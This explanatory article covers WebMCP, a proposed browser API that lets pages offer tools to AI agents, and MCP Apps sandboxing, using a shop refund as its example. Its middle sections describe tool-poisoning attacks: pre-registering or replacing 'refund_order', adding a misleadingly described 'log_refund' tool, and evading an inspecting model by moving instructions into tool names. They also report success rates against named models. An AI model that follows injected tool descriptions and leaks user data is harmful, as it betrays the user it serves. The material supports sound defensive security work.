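Using a separate profile has practical drawbacks. Google says that some accounts block sign-ins from an automated browser, and a half-finished edit in the manager's tab won't appear in another profile. These are good reasons to attach an agent to the everyday browser for some tasks, but probably not for a routine refund.

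A separate profile changes little for the refund itself, because the manager must sign in to the admin site in whichever browser the agent uses. But it does stop a misled agent from going on to the manager's bank or email. The profile doesn't confine the agent outside the browser, so a command-line assistant may still be able to read the manager's files. The shop could limit the remaining risk by creating a staff account that can only view orders and issue small refunds, and using that account in the agent's browser. The account's logs would also show which refunds came from the agent.

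## How can a web page offer its own functions to an agent?

An agent that works through an extension or a debugging connection has to find the refund button itself, and it may pick the wrong one. WebMCP is a proposed browser API that lets the shop supply the function directly. The admin page registers a refund tool with the browser, and when an agent calls it, the page's own JavaScript issues the refund. The shop doesn't have to build an MCP server, and the manager doesn't have to sign in again.

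### Registering a refund tool

The page for order 4417 could register its tool with this script, which follows the format in Klepper and Beaufort's *Imperative API* (2026):

```js
const removal = new AbortController();

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "refund_order",
  description: "Refund the customer for the order shown on this page.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
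      amount_gbp: { type: "number", minimum: 0.01, maximum: 38 }
    },
    required: ["amount_gbp"]
  },
  annotations: {
    readOnlyHint: false,
    consequentialHint: true,
    untrustedContentHint: false
  },
  execute: async ({ amount_gbp }, { signal }) => {
    const response = await fetch("/orders/4417/refunds", {
      method: "POST",
      headers: {
        "Content-Type": "application/json",
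        "X-CSRF-Token": csrfToken
      },
      body: JSON.stringify({ amount_gbp }),
      signal
    });
    return response.ok
      ? `Refunded £${amount_gbp} on order 4417.`
      : "The shop refused the refund.";
  }
}, { signal: removal.signal });
```

The name, description and schema look much like those of an MCP tool. The schema leaves out the order number, which the page supplies, but an agent that can open other pages would find a similar tool on the page for order 4418.

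The `execute` function sends the same request as the refund button, including the page's anti-forgery token, and the browser attaches the manager's cookie. The model can read the £38 limit in the schema, but the shop's server must still check the amount, because a request could be sent without going through this code.

The script uses two signals. The one inside `execute` lets the user or the agent cancel a call. Because the script passes this signal to `fetch`, cancelling stops the page from waiting for a reply, but it can't recall a refund request that has already reached the server. The signal on the last line lets the page remove the tool later.

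### From discovery to removal

Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) divides the work among the page, the browser and the agent. The agent may be part of the browser, come from an extension or run inside a web page, as a chat widget does. The refund goes through these steps:

1. The page registers `refund_order`, and the browser adds it to the tools it holds for that page.
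2. The manager asks for the refund, and the agent gets the list of tools from the browser. An agent inside a page does this with `getTools()`, which returns each tool's description, schema and annotations along with the origin that registered it.
3. The model chooses `refund_order` and supplies the amount. An agent inside a page passes these to the browser with `executeTool()`.
4. The browser runs the `execute` function in the admin page.
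5. The function's result returns to the agent through the browser. The page can also update what it displays, so the manager sees the refund appear.

A program outside the browser can also use the tools. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) describes an addition to the DevTools Protocol that lists a page's tools, calls them and logs agents' calls.

The page removes the tool by calling `removal.abort()`. An admin site that moves between orders without loading a new page needs to remove the old tool each time it changes orders. Otherwise, the manager could be looking at order 4418 while `refund_order` still refunds order 4417. Removing a tool used to break any call in progress, but since Chrome 153 the call can finish.

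The site would then register a new `refund_order` for order 4418. An agent might still hold a reference to the old tool, and a call meant for one order must not reach the other. The shared browser tests on Searchfox, Mozilla's site for browsing source code, include a test for this case.

An agent can also arrive too early. Many pages build themselves after loading, so an agent might read the list before the refund tool is on it and start looking for a button. Chrome 160 adds a method for this, `waitForToolsUntil()`, which Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* introduced on 26 November. The page passes it a promise, a JavaScript object that represents unfinished work:

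```js
const ready = document.modelContext.registerTool(
  refundTool, { signal: removal.signal }
);
document.modelContext.waitForToolsUntil?.(ready);
```

The browser signals its agents to wait until the promise settles. Chrome currently stops waiting after 10 seconds, so a faulty page can't hold up an agent forever. The question mark in the last line lets the script run in older versions that lack the method.

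### Turning a form into a tool

A site can also create a tool by adding attributes to an HTML form. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, explain how Chrome turns the form's fields into an input schema. With the anti-forgery token left out, the shop's form might look like this:

```html
<form toolname="refund_order"
      tooldescription="Refund the customer for the order shown on this page."
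      action="/orders/4417/refunds" method="post">
  <label for="amount">Amount in pounds</label>
  <input id="amount" name="amount_gbp" type="number"
         min="0.01" max="38" step="0.01" required>
  <button type="submit">Refund</button>
</form>
```

The label the manager reads also describes the field to the model. When an agent calls the tool, the browser moves the focus to the form and fills in the amount, and Chrome draws a dashed outline around the form. By default, the manager then has to click the button to submit it. If the form has the `toolautosubmit` attribute, the call can submit it as well.

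The default lets the manager check the amount before any money moves. But Microsoft points out that WebMCP doesn't stop an agent from using a site's other controls, so an agent that can click may be able to press the refund button itself.

When an agent triggers the form, the browser sets `agentInvoked` to true on the submit event. The page can use this to ask for extra confirmation or to record who started the refund. It can also return a result to the model with `respondWith()`, for example to explain why the form rejected an amount.

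### What the browser enforces and what the page only declares

The refund tool has the same access as the rest of the page's JavaScript. It uses the manager's existing session, so it needs no new token, and the site's own checks still apply. If the shop doesn't let this manager refund more than £50, a tool call for £500 fails just as a click would. A separate OAuth token would let the shop give the agent less authority than the manager has, but the shared session doesn't. Even if the page offers only a refund tool, the agent may still be able to click "Export customers".

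The browser does restrict which pages can offer tools and which other sites can reach them:

- WebMCP requires a secure context, which in practice means HTTPS or localhost.
- Each tool belongs to the document that registered it. When the manager leaves the page, the tool disappears, and the next page has to register its own.
- The page must be origin-isolated. An older browser feature lets two subdomains of one site agree to act as a single origin, and a site can keep that feature by sending the header `Origin-Agent-Cluster: ?0`. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), this header turns WebMCP off.
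- A frame from another origin can't register tools unless the page around it grants permission with `allow="tools"`. This is a Permissions Policy, a browser mechanism for controlling which features a page and its frames can use. A site can also use it to turn WebMCP off entirely.
- Pages from other origins can't see or call a tool unless the `exposedTo` option names them.

Suppose the admin page contains a support chat from `https://chat.example` in an iframe. For the chat's agent to use the refund tool, the shop must list that origin in `exposedTo` when it registers the tool, and the chat must request the shop's tools by listing the shop's origin in `fromOrigins`. The `exposedTo` option would also apply if the chat company's site embedded the admin page. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to be careful even with read-only tools, since a tool that lists a user's favourite products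 reveals something about that user.

These rules separate web pages from one another, but they don't stop an agent that works across several tabs from carrying the shop's data to another site. Chromium leaves preventing this to the agent, which should get the user's consent before passing on sensitive information. The rules also don't distinguish between scripts on the same page, so an advertising script in the admin page has the same access as the shop's own code.

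Annotations are the page's own statements about its tools. There are three main ones:

| Annotation | What the page declares | How an agent might use it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads information. | Call it without asking the user |
| `consequentialHint` | The tool does something significant or irreversible. | Ask the user first |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The result may contain text the site doesn't vouch for. | Handle the result with more suspicion |

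A tool that returns the delivery notes for order 4417 should set `untrustedContentHint` because the customer wrote the notes. The refund tool sets `consequentialHint` because it pays out money. A fourth annotation, `debugging`, marks tools meant for developers so that ordinary agents can ignore them. It is available from Chrome 156.

The browser doesn't check whether a function matches the label, description and schema that the page gives it. A dishonest shop could label a purchase tool as read-only in the hope that the agent won't ask the buyer to confirm. An honest shop has good reason to label its refund tool accurately, because it would lose money on mistaken refunds. An agent can therefore reasonably take a warning at face value, but it shouldn't treat the absence of one as a sign that a tool is safe.

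WebMCP doesn't itself require the manager to approve the refund. A page can register tools without any user action, and the agent or the browser determines whether the manager sees a prompt before a call. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) reviews how new proposals fit the web as a whole. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of its review, shows that TAG member Marcos Cáceres said in September that the permission layer was still missing. The draft specification does include `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets a tool ask the user for input while it runs. A shop can use this to add a confirmation step, but it can't protect people from a site that leaves that step out.

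### Why WebMCP is not an MCP transport

A page that uses WebMCP gives the browser a function, and the browser runs it. The page never exchanges MCP messages with the agent, so it doesn't answer a `tools/list` request or match the `id` of a JSON-RPC call. WebMCP also omits some things that MCP servers can offer, such as resources, as InfoQ (2026) notes. The W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, still compares pages that use the API to MCP servers, and the name suggests a version of MCP for the web. The TAG has asked whether there is time to rename it something like "Tools".

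An agent that uses MCP still needs the page's tools converted into the form it expects. Having the browser do this has several advantages. When MCP dropped sessions and added new headers in July 2026, a page with a WebMCP tool needed no update. An agent that doesn't use MCP can call the same tool. The browser can also identify which origin registered the tool, and can refuse a call or ask the user before running it. MCP-B, the earlier extension that relayed MCP messages from pages, needed its own controls for this because the browser handled those messages only as data passing between scripts.

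However, the refund tool exists only while the manager has the page open. A scheduled job that issues refunds overnight would have to open the admin site in a browser first, so a shop that wants such a job still has reason to run an MCP server. The shop could use the same refund code for the page and the server.

### How far the proposal has got

Engineers at Microsoft and Google first published the idea on 13 August 2025 in an explainer, *WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The API has changed considerably since then. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, reports that the developers removed `provideContext()` and `clearContext()` in March 2026 and replaced `unregisterTool()` with the abort signal a few weeks later. They then moved the API from `navigator`, which represents the browser, to `document`, which represents the page. Tiwari (2026),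 in *WebMCP in 2026*, dates that move to July and says it was made because tools belong to a document. Chrome 150 deprecated the old location, so many tutorials from before the summer are out of date.

WebMCP is a draft from a W3C community group. It is not a W3C standard or on the W3C standards track. The specification covers the JavaScript API, while the version for forms was still "being explored" in November, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*.

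Chrome and Edge have offered it through origin trials, in which a website registers to use an unfinished feature with its real visitors for a limited time. The published end dates for both trials have passed:

- Google approved Chrome's trial in May for versions 149 to 156 and estimated that the finished feature would ship in version 157. web.dev's *New to the web platform in October* (2026) lists version 156 among that month's stable releases. Google's documentation of 26 November still links to the trial, which suggests that it has continued, but gives no new end date.
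- Microsoft's *WebMCP*, the listing for Edge's trial, gave an end date of 17 November 2026. Microsoft's documentation of 2 December still tells developers how to join, specifies Edge 159 or later and refers them to the listing for the current date.

A shop that wants to use WebMCP now should therefore check that its trial token still works, and keep its ordinary refund button in any case.

Other companies have adopted WebMCP although it is not yet a standard. ChatGPT's built-in browser supports it, and Brave has an experimental version in its assistant, Leo. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products.

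Apple's WebKit team formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June. The unofficial guide understates this opposition by listing Safari's position as under discussion. A Mozilla reviewer proposed a neutral position in June, according to neilosman-com.pages.dev's *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026). By October, Google was changing the API to win Mozilla's support. Google's Dominic Farolino, who works on the proposal, says Mozilla favours the JavaScript version, but Mozilla had not settled its official position in early November.

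### Should agents have their own way into a page?

Supporters argue mainly that a tool call is quicker and more reliable than working through a page. The browser-automation server described earlier needed five calls to issue the refund, while a WebMCP agent might need one call once it has the list of tools. Idan Levin told the TAG that in a benchmark by Levin's company, agents that worked from the page's structure cost about 5 to 10 times as much per task as agents using WebMCP and took 4 to 5 times as long. Farolino cited similar results from independent developers. Both sets of figures come from people who favour the proposal, but it is plausible that WebMCP is cheaper and faster, because an agent that clicks has to reread the page after each step.

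WebKit objects that sites should fix their pages instead. WebKit's Mike Wyrzykowski calls a page that agents find hard to use "a gap in the page's own semantics", a comment that Grigsby (2026) quotes with approval in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. WebKit wants sites to close that gap with HTML and ARIA, the attributes that describe a page to screen readers, so that people benefit too. Gustafson shares this concern in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, and some TAG members worry that WebMCP will give developers less reason to make their pages accessible.

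Farolino replied that Apple's own Siri operates Mac apps through App Intents, a system of declared functions much like WebMCP, even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify storefronts, argued that nobody could define HTML elements in advance for everything shops want to offer, such as searching a store's policies. Levin added that HTML that could describe every action, its inputs and its effects would be equivalent to WebMCP.

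Some TAG members want the developers to finish the version for forms first. Farolino answered with figures from Chrome's trial, in which sites had registered tools about 172 million times through JavaScript and about 20,000 times through forms. These figures are weak evidence of what developers prefer, because a page registers its tools again each time it loads, and a few large platforms could account for most of the total. Minutes from a meeting the same week also give a much higher figure for forms, "a couple million".

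The better argument is that many tasks, such as adding an overlay in a picture editor, don't fit a form. The refund does fit one, and there the TAG members have a point. One well-labelled form would serve the manager, a screen reader and the agent, and the shop would have only one set of rules to maintain. With a separate tool, a developer might add a check to the refund button and forget to add it to the tool. Chromium acknowledges that sites may duplicate code, though it hopes most tools will be thin wrappers around a site's existing code.

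A related complaint is that people can't see or use the tools. In *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, Valkhof (2026) likes the API but objects that agents get a neat description of each action while people struggle with badly built forms. Valkhof suggests that browsers list a page's tools in their own interface, where anyone could use them. That would also let the manager check what the page offers an agent.

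WebKit also doubts that tools will be as reliable as supporters hope. A model still chooses a tool by its name and description. WebKit's comment, reproduced in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, quotes the specification's warning that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." A button's label can also misdescribe what the button does, as LayerX showed by relabelling one in Google Drive. But a person watching the screen can see the button and what happens around it, whereas a tool call may not be visible on the page unless the site shows it.

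The TAG's Matthew Atkinson argued that building WebMCP into browsers while its security and privacy problems remain unsolved would make matters worse. Farolino answered that agents already use the web and can type private information into the wrong site's form, so their developers have to solve those problems whether or not WebMCP exists. Farolino is right that most of the defences belong in the agent, but WebMCP tools can also make actions such as refunds easier for an agent that someone has misled.

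In an interim view published on 26 October, the TAG accepted that WebMCP addresses real problems with slow and brittle agents, but said its members' concerns should be dealt with before the API ships. The members hadn't agreed on how much each concern matters for the web's architecture. Their final review was taking longer than usual, partly because they also planned a separate document on agents that browse the web. The delay gave them time to consider Mozilla's updated position.

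## What can other scripts on the page do to those tools?

If the shop's admin page loads an analytics script from an outside supplier's server, the browser runs the script as part of the page and gives it the page's origin. The script can therefore register WebMCP tools, and an agent can't distinguish them from the shop's own. The same is true of advertising scripts and shared code libraries. An attacker who breaks into even a trusted supplier can run code on every page that loads the supplier's script.

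WebMCP's access rules don't cover this case. In their *security privacy questionnaire* for reviewers, the proposal's developers answer a question about first-party and third-party contexts by describing the permission that frames need and the `exposedTo` list. Both separate one document from another, but the analytics script is in the same document as the refund tool.

### Three ways to interfere with a refund

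The browser rejects a second tool with the same name as an existing one. This stops a hostile script from replacing `refund_order` by registering a duplicate, but the script can still register the name first. If the analytics script loads first and registers its own `refund_order`, the shop's registration fails, and the agent sends the £38 refund call to the attacker's function.

A script that loads later can remove the shop's tool and register a substitute. The shop's page keeps an abort controller to remove the tool when the manager moves to another order, and any script that obtains the controller can do the same. The shop can make this harder by creating the controller inside a JavaScript module, whose variables other scripts can't read. But a hostile script that runs before the shop's code could replace the browser function that creates controllers and keep a reference to each one.

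Alternatively, the script can leave the shop's tool alone and add another, such as `log_refund`, that it describes as a required step before any refund. The agent may call it with the customer's name and order details, then issue the refund as usual. The customer still receives the £38, so the manager has no reason to suspect anything. Unlike taking over the name `refund_order`, this attack is a form of prompt injection and works only if the model acts on the description.

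### How often the attacks worked

In June, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested these attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who attacked browser extensions.) The agents had four tasks, each requiring three tools in a fixed order:

- find an article and save it to a knowledge base
- turn weekly sales data into a report and email it to managers
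- apply a coupon and check out of an online shop
- update a graphics driver

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server. The tool sent the data as soon as the agent called it, so the success rate is in effect the share of runs in which the agent called the tool. They separately recorded whether the agent finished the user's task.

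| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Registering its name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Adding a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Putting the instruction in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
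| Combining a misleading description with another technique | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Replacement and early registration nearly always worked because the attacker's tool had the expected name and the model had nothing to detect. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, called the attacker's tool in every run, so better models probably won't solve this problem. The success of misleading descriptions depends more on the model. Between the two generations, their success rate fell from 75% to 38% for Claude but rose slightly for GPT, from 72% to 78%.

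Users might find a replaced tool harder to notice in a real attack than the low completion rates suggest. The fake tools in this experiment usually stopped the work at its first step, but the researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could return a convincing success message instead. A fake `refund_order` could report that it had refunded £38, and the manager might not learn otherwise until the customer complained. Misleading descriptions are harder to notice even without a fake success message, since the agent still completed 81% of the tasks. The researchers didn't test whether people would spot any of the attacks.

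The very long description had 1,203 words, mostly filler about compliance standards, with the malicious instruction in roughly the first 40 words. Claude ignored the instruction in all 40 of its runs, but Gemini followed it in 72% of its runs. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to keep tool descriptions under 500 characters. An agent that cut longer descriptions to that length would probably keep the malicious instruction, so rejecting the tool would be safer.

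### When the script has to act

In a separate timing test, replacement worked every time if the script acted before the agent started, but never after the agent had read the list of tools. Lee and colleagues conclude that the script has to replace the tool before the agent first calls it. Their results suggest it has to act even earlier, because in two of the three failed tests the script also replaced the tool before the first call. The agent's software may have kept the original tool after reading the list.

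If so, replacing a tool would not affect the shop manager's agent once it had the list. However, in the main experiment the script replaced the tool partway through the task and still succeeded in 94% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the timing test.

Misleading descriptions lose their effect more gradually. They succeeded in 82% of runs when the script added the tool before the agent had handled any sensitive data, in 62% when it added the tool afterwards, and in 28% when it added the tool just before the final action. An analytics script normally loads with the page, so it could usually add a tool before the agent handles sensitive data.

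### Names and false labels

The researchers also varied the parts of a malicious tool called `audit_logger` one at a time. A misleading description alone succeeded in 93% of runs, a false read-only label alone in 87%, and the two together in all of them. Misleading text in the input schema worked only on Gemini.

The 87% figure probably overstates the label's effect. No model called the harmless-looking comparison tool, but that tool also had a different name, `diagnostic_probe`. Lee and colleagues found that models called a tool named `audit_logger` even when its description was neutral, so part of the effect came from the name. When they tried a read-only label on differently named tools across all four tasks, it succeeded in only 6% of runs. The first test also used a single task and possibly as few as five runs per model, since every model's score was a multiple of 20%.

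In the wider test, a tool with a neutral name and description got no calls, while tools with plausible names such as `report_formatter` succeeded in 39% of runs. The researchers attribute this to the name, but the description of `report_formatter` also warned that unformatted reports might display incorrectly.

A hostile script, like a dishonest shop, could also falsely label a tool as read-only to avoid a confirmation prompt, a harm the study didn't measure. In separate guidance, Chrome for Developers (2026) tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly indicates otherwise.

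### Giving each tool an owner

In August, the same group proposed a defence in *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The browser would give a script an ownership credential when the script registers a tool. The script would have to present this credential, which other scripts can't forge, to remove or overwrite the tool. In tests, the defence reduced successful overwrites from 20 of 20 attempts to none, and the result for removals was the same.

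The credential proves that a script registered a particular tool, but not who wrote the script. The analytics script would receive a valid credential for `log_refund`, just as the shop's code would for its own tools. If it registered `refund_order` first, it would own that name, and the browser would protect the attacker's tool from the shop. The researchers list this as a remaining limitation. Ownership credentials therefore don't stop the attack that succeeded in every run in June.

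The proposed browser also monitors what each tool does and gives it a trust label. If a tool is declared read-only but sends a network request, the browser marks it as untrusted. The browser does this after the call, so it can't prevent the first leak. The rule would also need refining for real sites, because a tool that only reads data, such as one that looks up order 4417, may have to send a request to the shop's server.

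### One model to read and another to act

The other half of Phalanx divides the agent in two. An inspecting model that can't call tools reads their descriptions, input schemas and returned text. An acting model can call tools, but it receives suspicious text only after the inspecting model has approved it. The researchers compared this arrangement with weaker defences, counting successful attacks in 80 runs each:

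| Defence | Attacks in descriptions | Attacks in returned text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Browser's trust labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Removing text by fixed rules | 25 | 2 |
| Inspecting model | 0 | 2 |

The trust labels made little difference because the malicious tools had valid credentials. The labels also couldn't account for the text a tool returns, which doesn't exist when the tool registers. Fixed rules could strip out a malicious description but left the tool's name unchanged. With those rules in place, attacks never succeeded when the name was irrelevant to the task, but they succeeded in 70% of runs when the name sounded like an essential step.

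The inspecting model didn't measurably reduce the agent's usefulness. The protected agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, compared with 61 when there was no attack, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An undefended agent under attack completed more, 66, because a malicious tool with a fitting name led it through a fuller checkout process. Lee and colleagues therefore warn against judging a defence by comparison with an undefended agent under attack.

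Another test covered tool output that stays in the conversation after the tool is removed. A tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction was still in the agent's history. When the system also stopped trusting the tool's earlier output, the rate fell to zero. The shop's page has the same problem if it removes the refund tool between orders but the agent keeps reading text from the previous order.

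Most of these tests used fixed attacks. The researchers also tried an attacker who knew the inspecting model's instructions and could see whether each attempt worked. This attacker got past 15 of 16 description checks, typically after one rewrite, by moving the instruction from the description to the tool's name. The earlier test of names hadn't exposed this weakness because the inspecting model could still find the malicious description.

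Lee and colleagues suggest making the agent wait until the inspecting model has checked all of a tool's text, including its name. This should stop calls made before the inspection finishes. But a tool called `verify_refund` with an innocent description might still pass if its JavaScript were harmful, because neither model reads the JavaScript.

### How far to trust the results

All these figures come from one research group, and no other group appears to have repeated either study. The closest is *WebMCP Attack Lab*, an experiment from 5 November in which the developer gramli built a mock electronics shop with ten WebMCP tools and tried to make an agent exceed its budget. The shop itself was hostile, so the experiment didn't test one script interfering with another's tools.

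Both studies used a JavaScript stand-in from the MCP-B project rather than Chrome's own version of WebMCP, and in the June study the agent ran in a separate program rather than inside a browser. The August study also emulated its ownership credentials in JavaScript. A browser could protect them better because page scripts can't alter its internal code. That might make the defence stronger in practice, but the browser would still need a way to determine which scripts to trust.

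Newer models have replaced the three tested in June, so the rates for misleading descriptions are already out of date. The results for early registration should last longer because they follow from two rules that the model can't change: scripts on a page share its origin, and the first script to register a name keeps it. The driver update is the least realistic of the four tasks, since an ordinary web page can't install a driver.

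The API has also changed. The June study used its old location, and the August study followed the draft of 17 June. In November, after both studies, Chrome for Developers introduced the `waitForToolsUntil()` method, so neither study could test it. Any script on the page could presumably call this method to make agents wait, which might give a hostile script more time to replace a tool before an agent reads the list.

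### Does a hostile script need the agent?

A script that can tamper with the refund tool already controls the admin page. It can read the customer list and the anti-forgery token, and it can issue refunds without any AI by sending the shop requests with the manager's cookie. An attacker who wants only the shop's data or money therefore gains little by hijacking a WebMCP tool.

The agent adds to the risk when it has access to data that the page lacks. Trail of Bits warns that a browser agent gets the same access to data and credentials as the user, often across banking, health and social media sites. The same-origin policy prevents the analytics script from reading the manager's email. But an agent that has just read an email about order 4417 might pass the email's contents to `log_refund`, and the script would then receive them.

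The agent may also volunteer personal information. Slides from a November 2025 discussion, W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, cite the proposal's example of an agent shopping for a dress. The user never states a size, but the agent knows it and gives it to the shop. A hostile tool could collect other details in the same way by listing them as inputs.

The developers have disagreed about how much of this risk belongs to WebMCP. At a meeting in April, Dominic Farolino described an agent as an extension of the user and said an attacker could already trick the user into the same actions. In *Add security and privacy questionnaire*, a thread started by victorhuangwq, a reviewer weakened a similar comparison by pointing out that an agent can hand over data semi-automatically, without the person explicitly sharing it. A manager would probably wonder why a refund form had a field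 for an email about a different customer, but an agent might fill it in.

Farolino told the W3C TAG that W3C's Security Interest Group was sympathetic to the view that agents' developers have to solve such problems. That is a good argument for limiting what an agent carries between sites, but not for letting an analytics script register a tool in the shop's name.

The two studies provide little evidence about the extra harm. They measured whether agents sent task data to an attacker, and much of that data was already available to the page. Neither tested an agent that held private information from another site. Neither ran the same attacks on an agent that works by reading and clicking the page. A hostile script could also mislead that kind of agent by changing the text or buttons. The results therefore show that WebMCP tools can mislead agents, but not whether agents are easier to mislead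 through these tools than through ordinary pages.

### Telling one script from another

In June, the researchers tried a simple defence that linked each tool to the source of the script that registered it. It rejected a duplicate name from a different source and limited the data third-party tools could receive. No data reached the attacker under any of the five main attacks, even though agents were still fooled into calling the target tool in most attempts.

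However, the test software already had data on which source each script came from, whereas a browser applying WebMCP's current rules uses only the page's origin. The rule as the researchers describe it would also favour an attacker who registered first, so the perfect result against early registration presumably depended on the software having data on which source was legitimate.

Lee and colleagues propose two additions to the WebMCP specification. The first is script provenance, a record the browser keeps of which script registered each tool. Page code can't supply this reliably, because a hostile script can fake the usual signs of where code came from. The second is a list in which the site declares which scripts it trusts to offer tools. The researchers compare it to a Content Security Policy, a browser mechanism that lets a site specify where its scripts may come from. They haven't tested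 either proposal.

Provenance and a list of who may register tools would work best together. Provenance could show that `log_refund` came from the analytics supplier, but not whether the shop had asked the supplier to provide it. The list would let the shop allow the analytics script to run but not to register tools. If the script tried to claim `refund_order` before the shop did, it would fail, and the name would stay free for the shop. Most sites would need only a short list, since few suppliers need to offer tools.

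Many sites combine their own code and outside libraries into one file before publishing it. The browser would attribute all of the code to a single source, so it would treat a malicious library in the file the same as the site's own code. A trusted supplier could also be hacked.

Even a perfect record of who registered a tool wouldn't guarantee what happens when it runs. The shop's `refund_order` uses the browser's `fetch` function to contact the server. Another script on the page can replace `fetch` and read or change the refund request, while the tool still appears to come from the shop. Provenance and a trust list would therefore make impersonation harder, but they couldn't make a page safe once it had loaded hostile code. They would be most useful for keeping an ordinary supplier's script from offering tools to the agent, which the browser could enforce without relying on a model's judgment.

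The W3C community group that develops WebMCP has known about the gap since at least 19 February, when it discussed letting a company choose which agents could use its tools (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). Farolino doubted that a page could enforce that choice against code running in the page, because "it is all first-party script" and the same-origin policy can't separate it.

Two months later, the group's chair put Yoav Weiss's issue "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context" on the agenda ("3P" means third-party). The discussion turned to frames, and the group agreed on the `exposedTo` option, according to the minutes for 16 April in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). By 25 June, the group had approved its security and privacy texts and was ready to send them for wider review, according to W3C (2026) minutes. The questionnaire among those texts still describes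 no way to separate scripts within a page.

Even before the specification changes, the shop can keep advertising and analytics scripts off the pages where staff issue refunds. If it needs an outside widget there, it can load the widget in an iframe from another origin, where the widget can't register tools without permission or reach the page's own JavaScript. It can also turn WebMCP off on any page that must load outside scripts directly, though those scripts could still use the manager's session.

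## How are tool interfaces isolated when they appear inside a chat?

WebMCP lets an agent use functions in the shop's page. With MCP Apps, an official extension to the Model Context Protocol, the shop's MCP server instead supplies a small web interface, such as a form, chart or checkout, which the assistant displays in the conversation. The manager can see order 4417 in the chat and click a "Refund £38" button without opening the admin site. This means the chat application has to run another company's code inside its own page.

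Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025) proposed the MCP Apps extension in *SEP-1865* to replace several incompatible designs, including OpenAI's Apps SDK, which serves the same purpose in ChatGPT. ChatGPT has supported MCP Apps since February 2026. In *Add UI to your MCP server*, OpenAI now tells developers to use MCP Apps for new interfaces and to keep the older `window.openai` functions for features that MCP Apps lacks.

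### From a tool to a frame

A tool names its interface in its metadata. The shop might offer these two tools, shown here without their input schemas:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "show_refund_form",
    "description": "Show an order with a refund button.",
    "_meta": {
      "ui": {
        "resourceUri": "ui://shop/refund-form",
        "visibility": ["model"]
      }
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "refund_order",
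    "description": "Refund an order.",
    "_meta": { "ui": { "visibility": ["app"] } }
  }
]
```

The `ui://` address identifies an HTML template that the chat application (the host) fetches from the shop's server. The order details arrive separately, so the host can inspect and cache the template before any tool runs. A host that doesn't support MCP Apps shows the tool's text result instead.

The `visibility` setting controls whether the model, the interface or both can call a tool. Both can by default, so the shop has to explicitly limit `refund_order` to its own interface. The host then leaves that tool off the model's list. A model misled by a customer's delivery notes could still open the refund form, but it couldn't issue the refund.

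A web-based host loads the template inside two nested iframes. The outer one, called the sandbox proxy, is a fixed page on a different origin from the chat. It creates the inner frame, loads the shop's HTML there and relays messages. In ChatGPT, the outer frame has an address under `web-sandbox.oaiusercontent.com`.

### What the sandbox blocks

The separate origin stops the shop's code from reading the chat page, its cookies or its storage. The iframe's `sandbox` attribute removes further abilities, and the host restores the ones it wants to allow:

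| Setting | What it lets the frame do |
|---|---|
| `allow-scripts` | Run JavaScript |
| `allow-forms` | Submit HTML forms |
| `allow-popups` | Open new windows |
| `allow-modals` | Show alert and confirmation boxes |
| `allow-downloads` | Save files to the computer |
| `allow-top-navigation` | Replace the whole chat page with another page |
| `allow-same-origin` | Keep its normal origin instead of a unique one that matches nothing |

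MCP Apps leaves out `allow-downloads`, so a frame can save a file only by sending a request to the host. A2UI, an interface project that can embed MCP Apps, gives the inner frame the first four settings and forbids the last two.

A2UI warns that a frame with both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` can remove its own sandbox if it shares an origin with the page around it, because its script can then edit that page. The MCP Apps specification requires both settings for the outer frame, which is safe because that frame and the chat have different origins. The inner frame needs more care if it shares the outer frame's origin, as Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) found it does in ChatGPT (*Confused ChatGPT*). There, only the sandbox attribute separates the app's code from the outer frame, though the same-origin policy still protects the main ChatGPT page from both frames.

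### What the content security policy blocks

The host also gives the frame a Content Security Policy, built from the domains that the shop's server declares:

| Declared field | What the browser blocks for domains not listed |
|---|---|
| `connectDomains` | Requests for data, and WebSocket connections |
| `resourceDomains` | Scripts, styles, images, fonts and media |
| `frameDomains` | Pages in further iframes |
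| `baseUriDomains` | Use as the base address for the page's relative links |

The host may tighten this policy but must not allow an undeclared domain. A refund form needs no outside domains, because it can send everything through the host. If the form contacted the shop's API directly, the shop would have to list the API's domain and might also need to allow the frame's origin through CORS.

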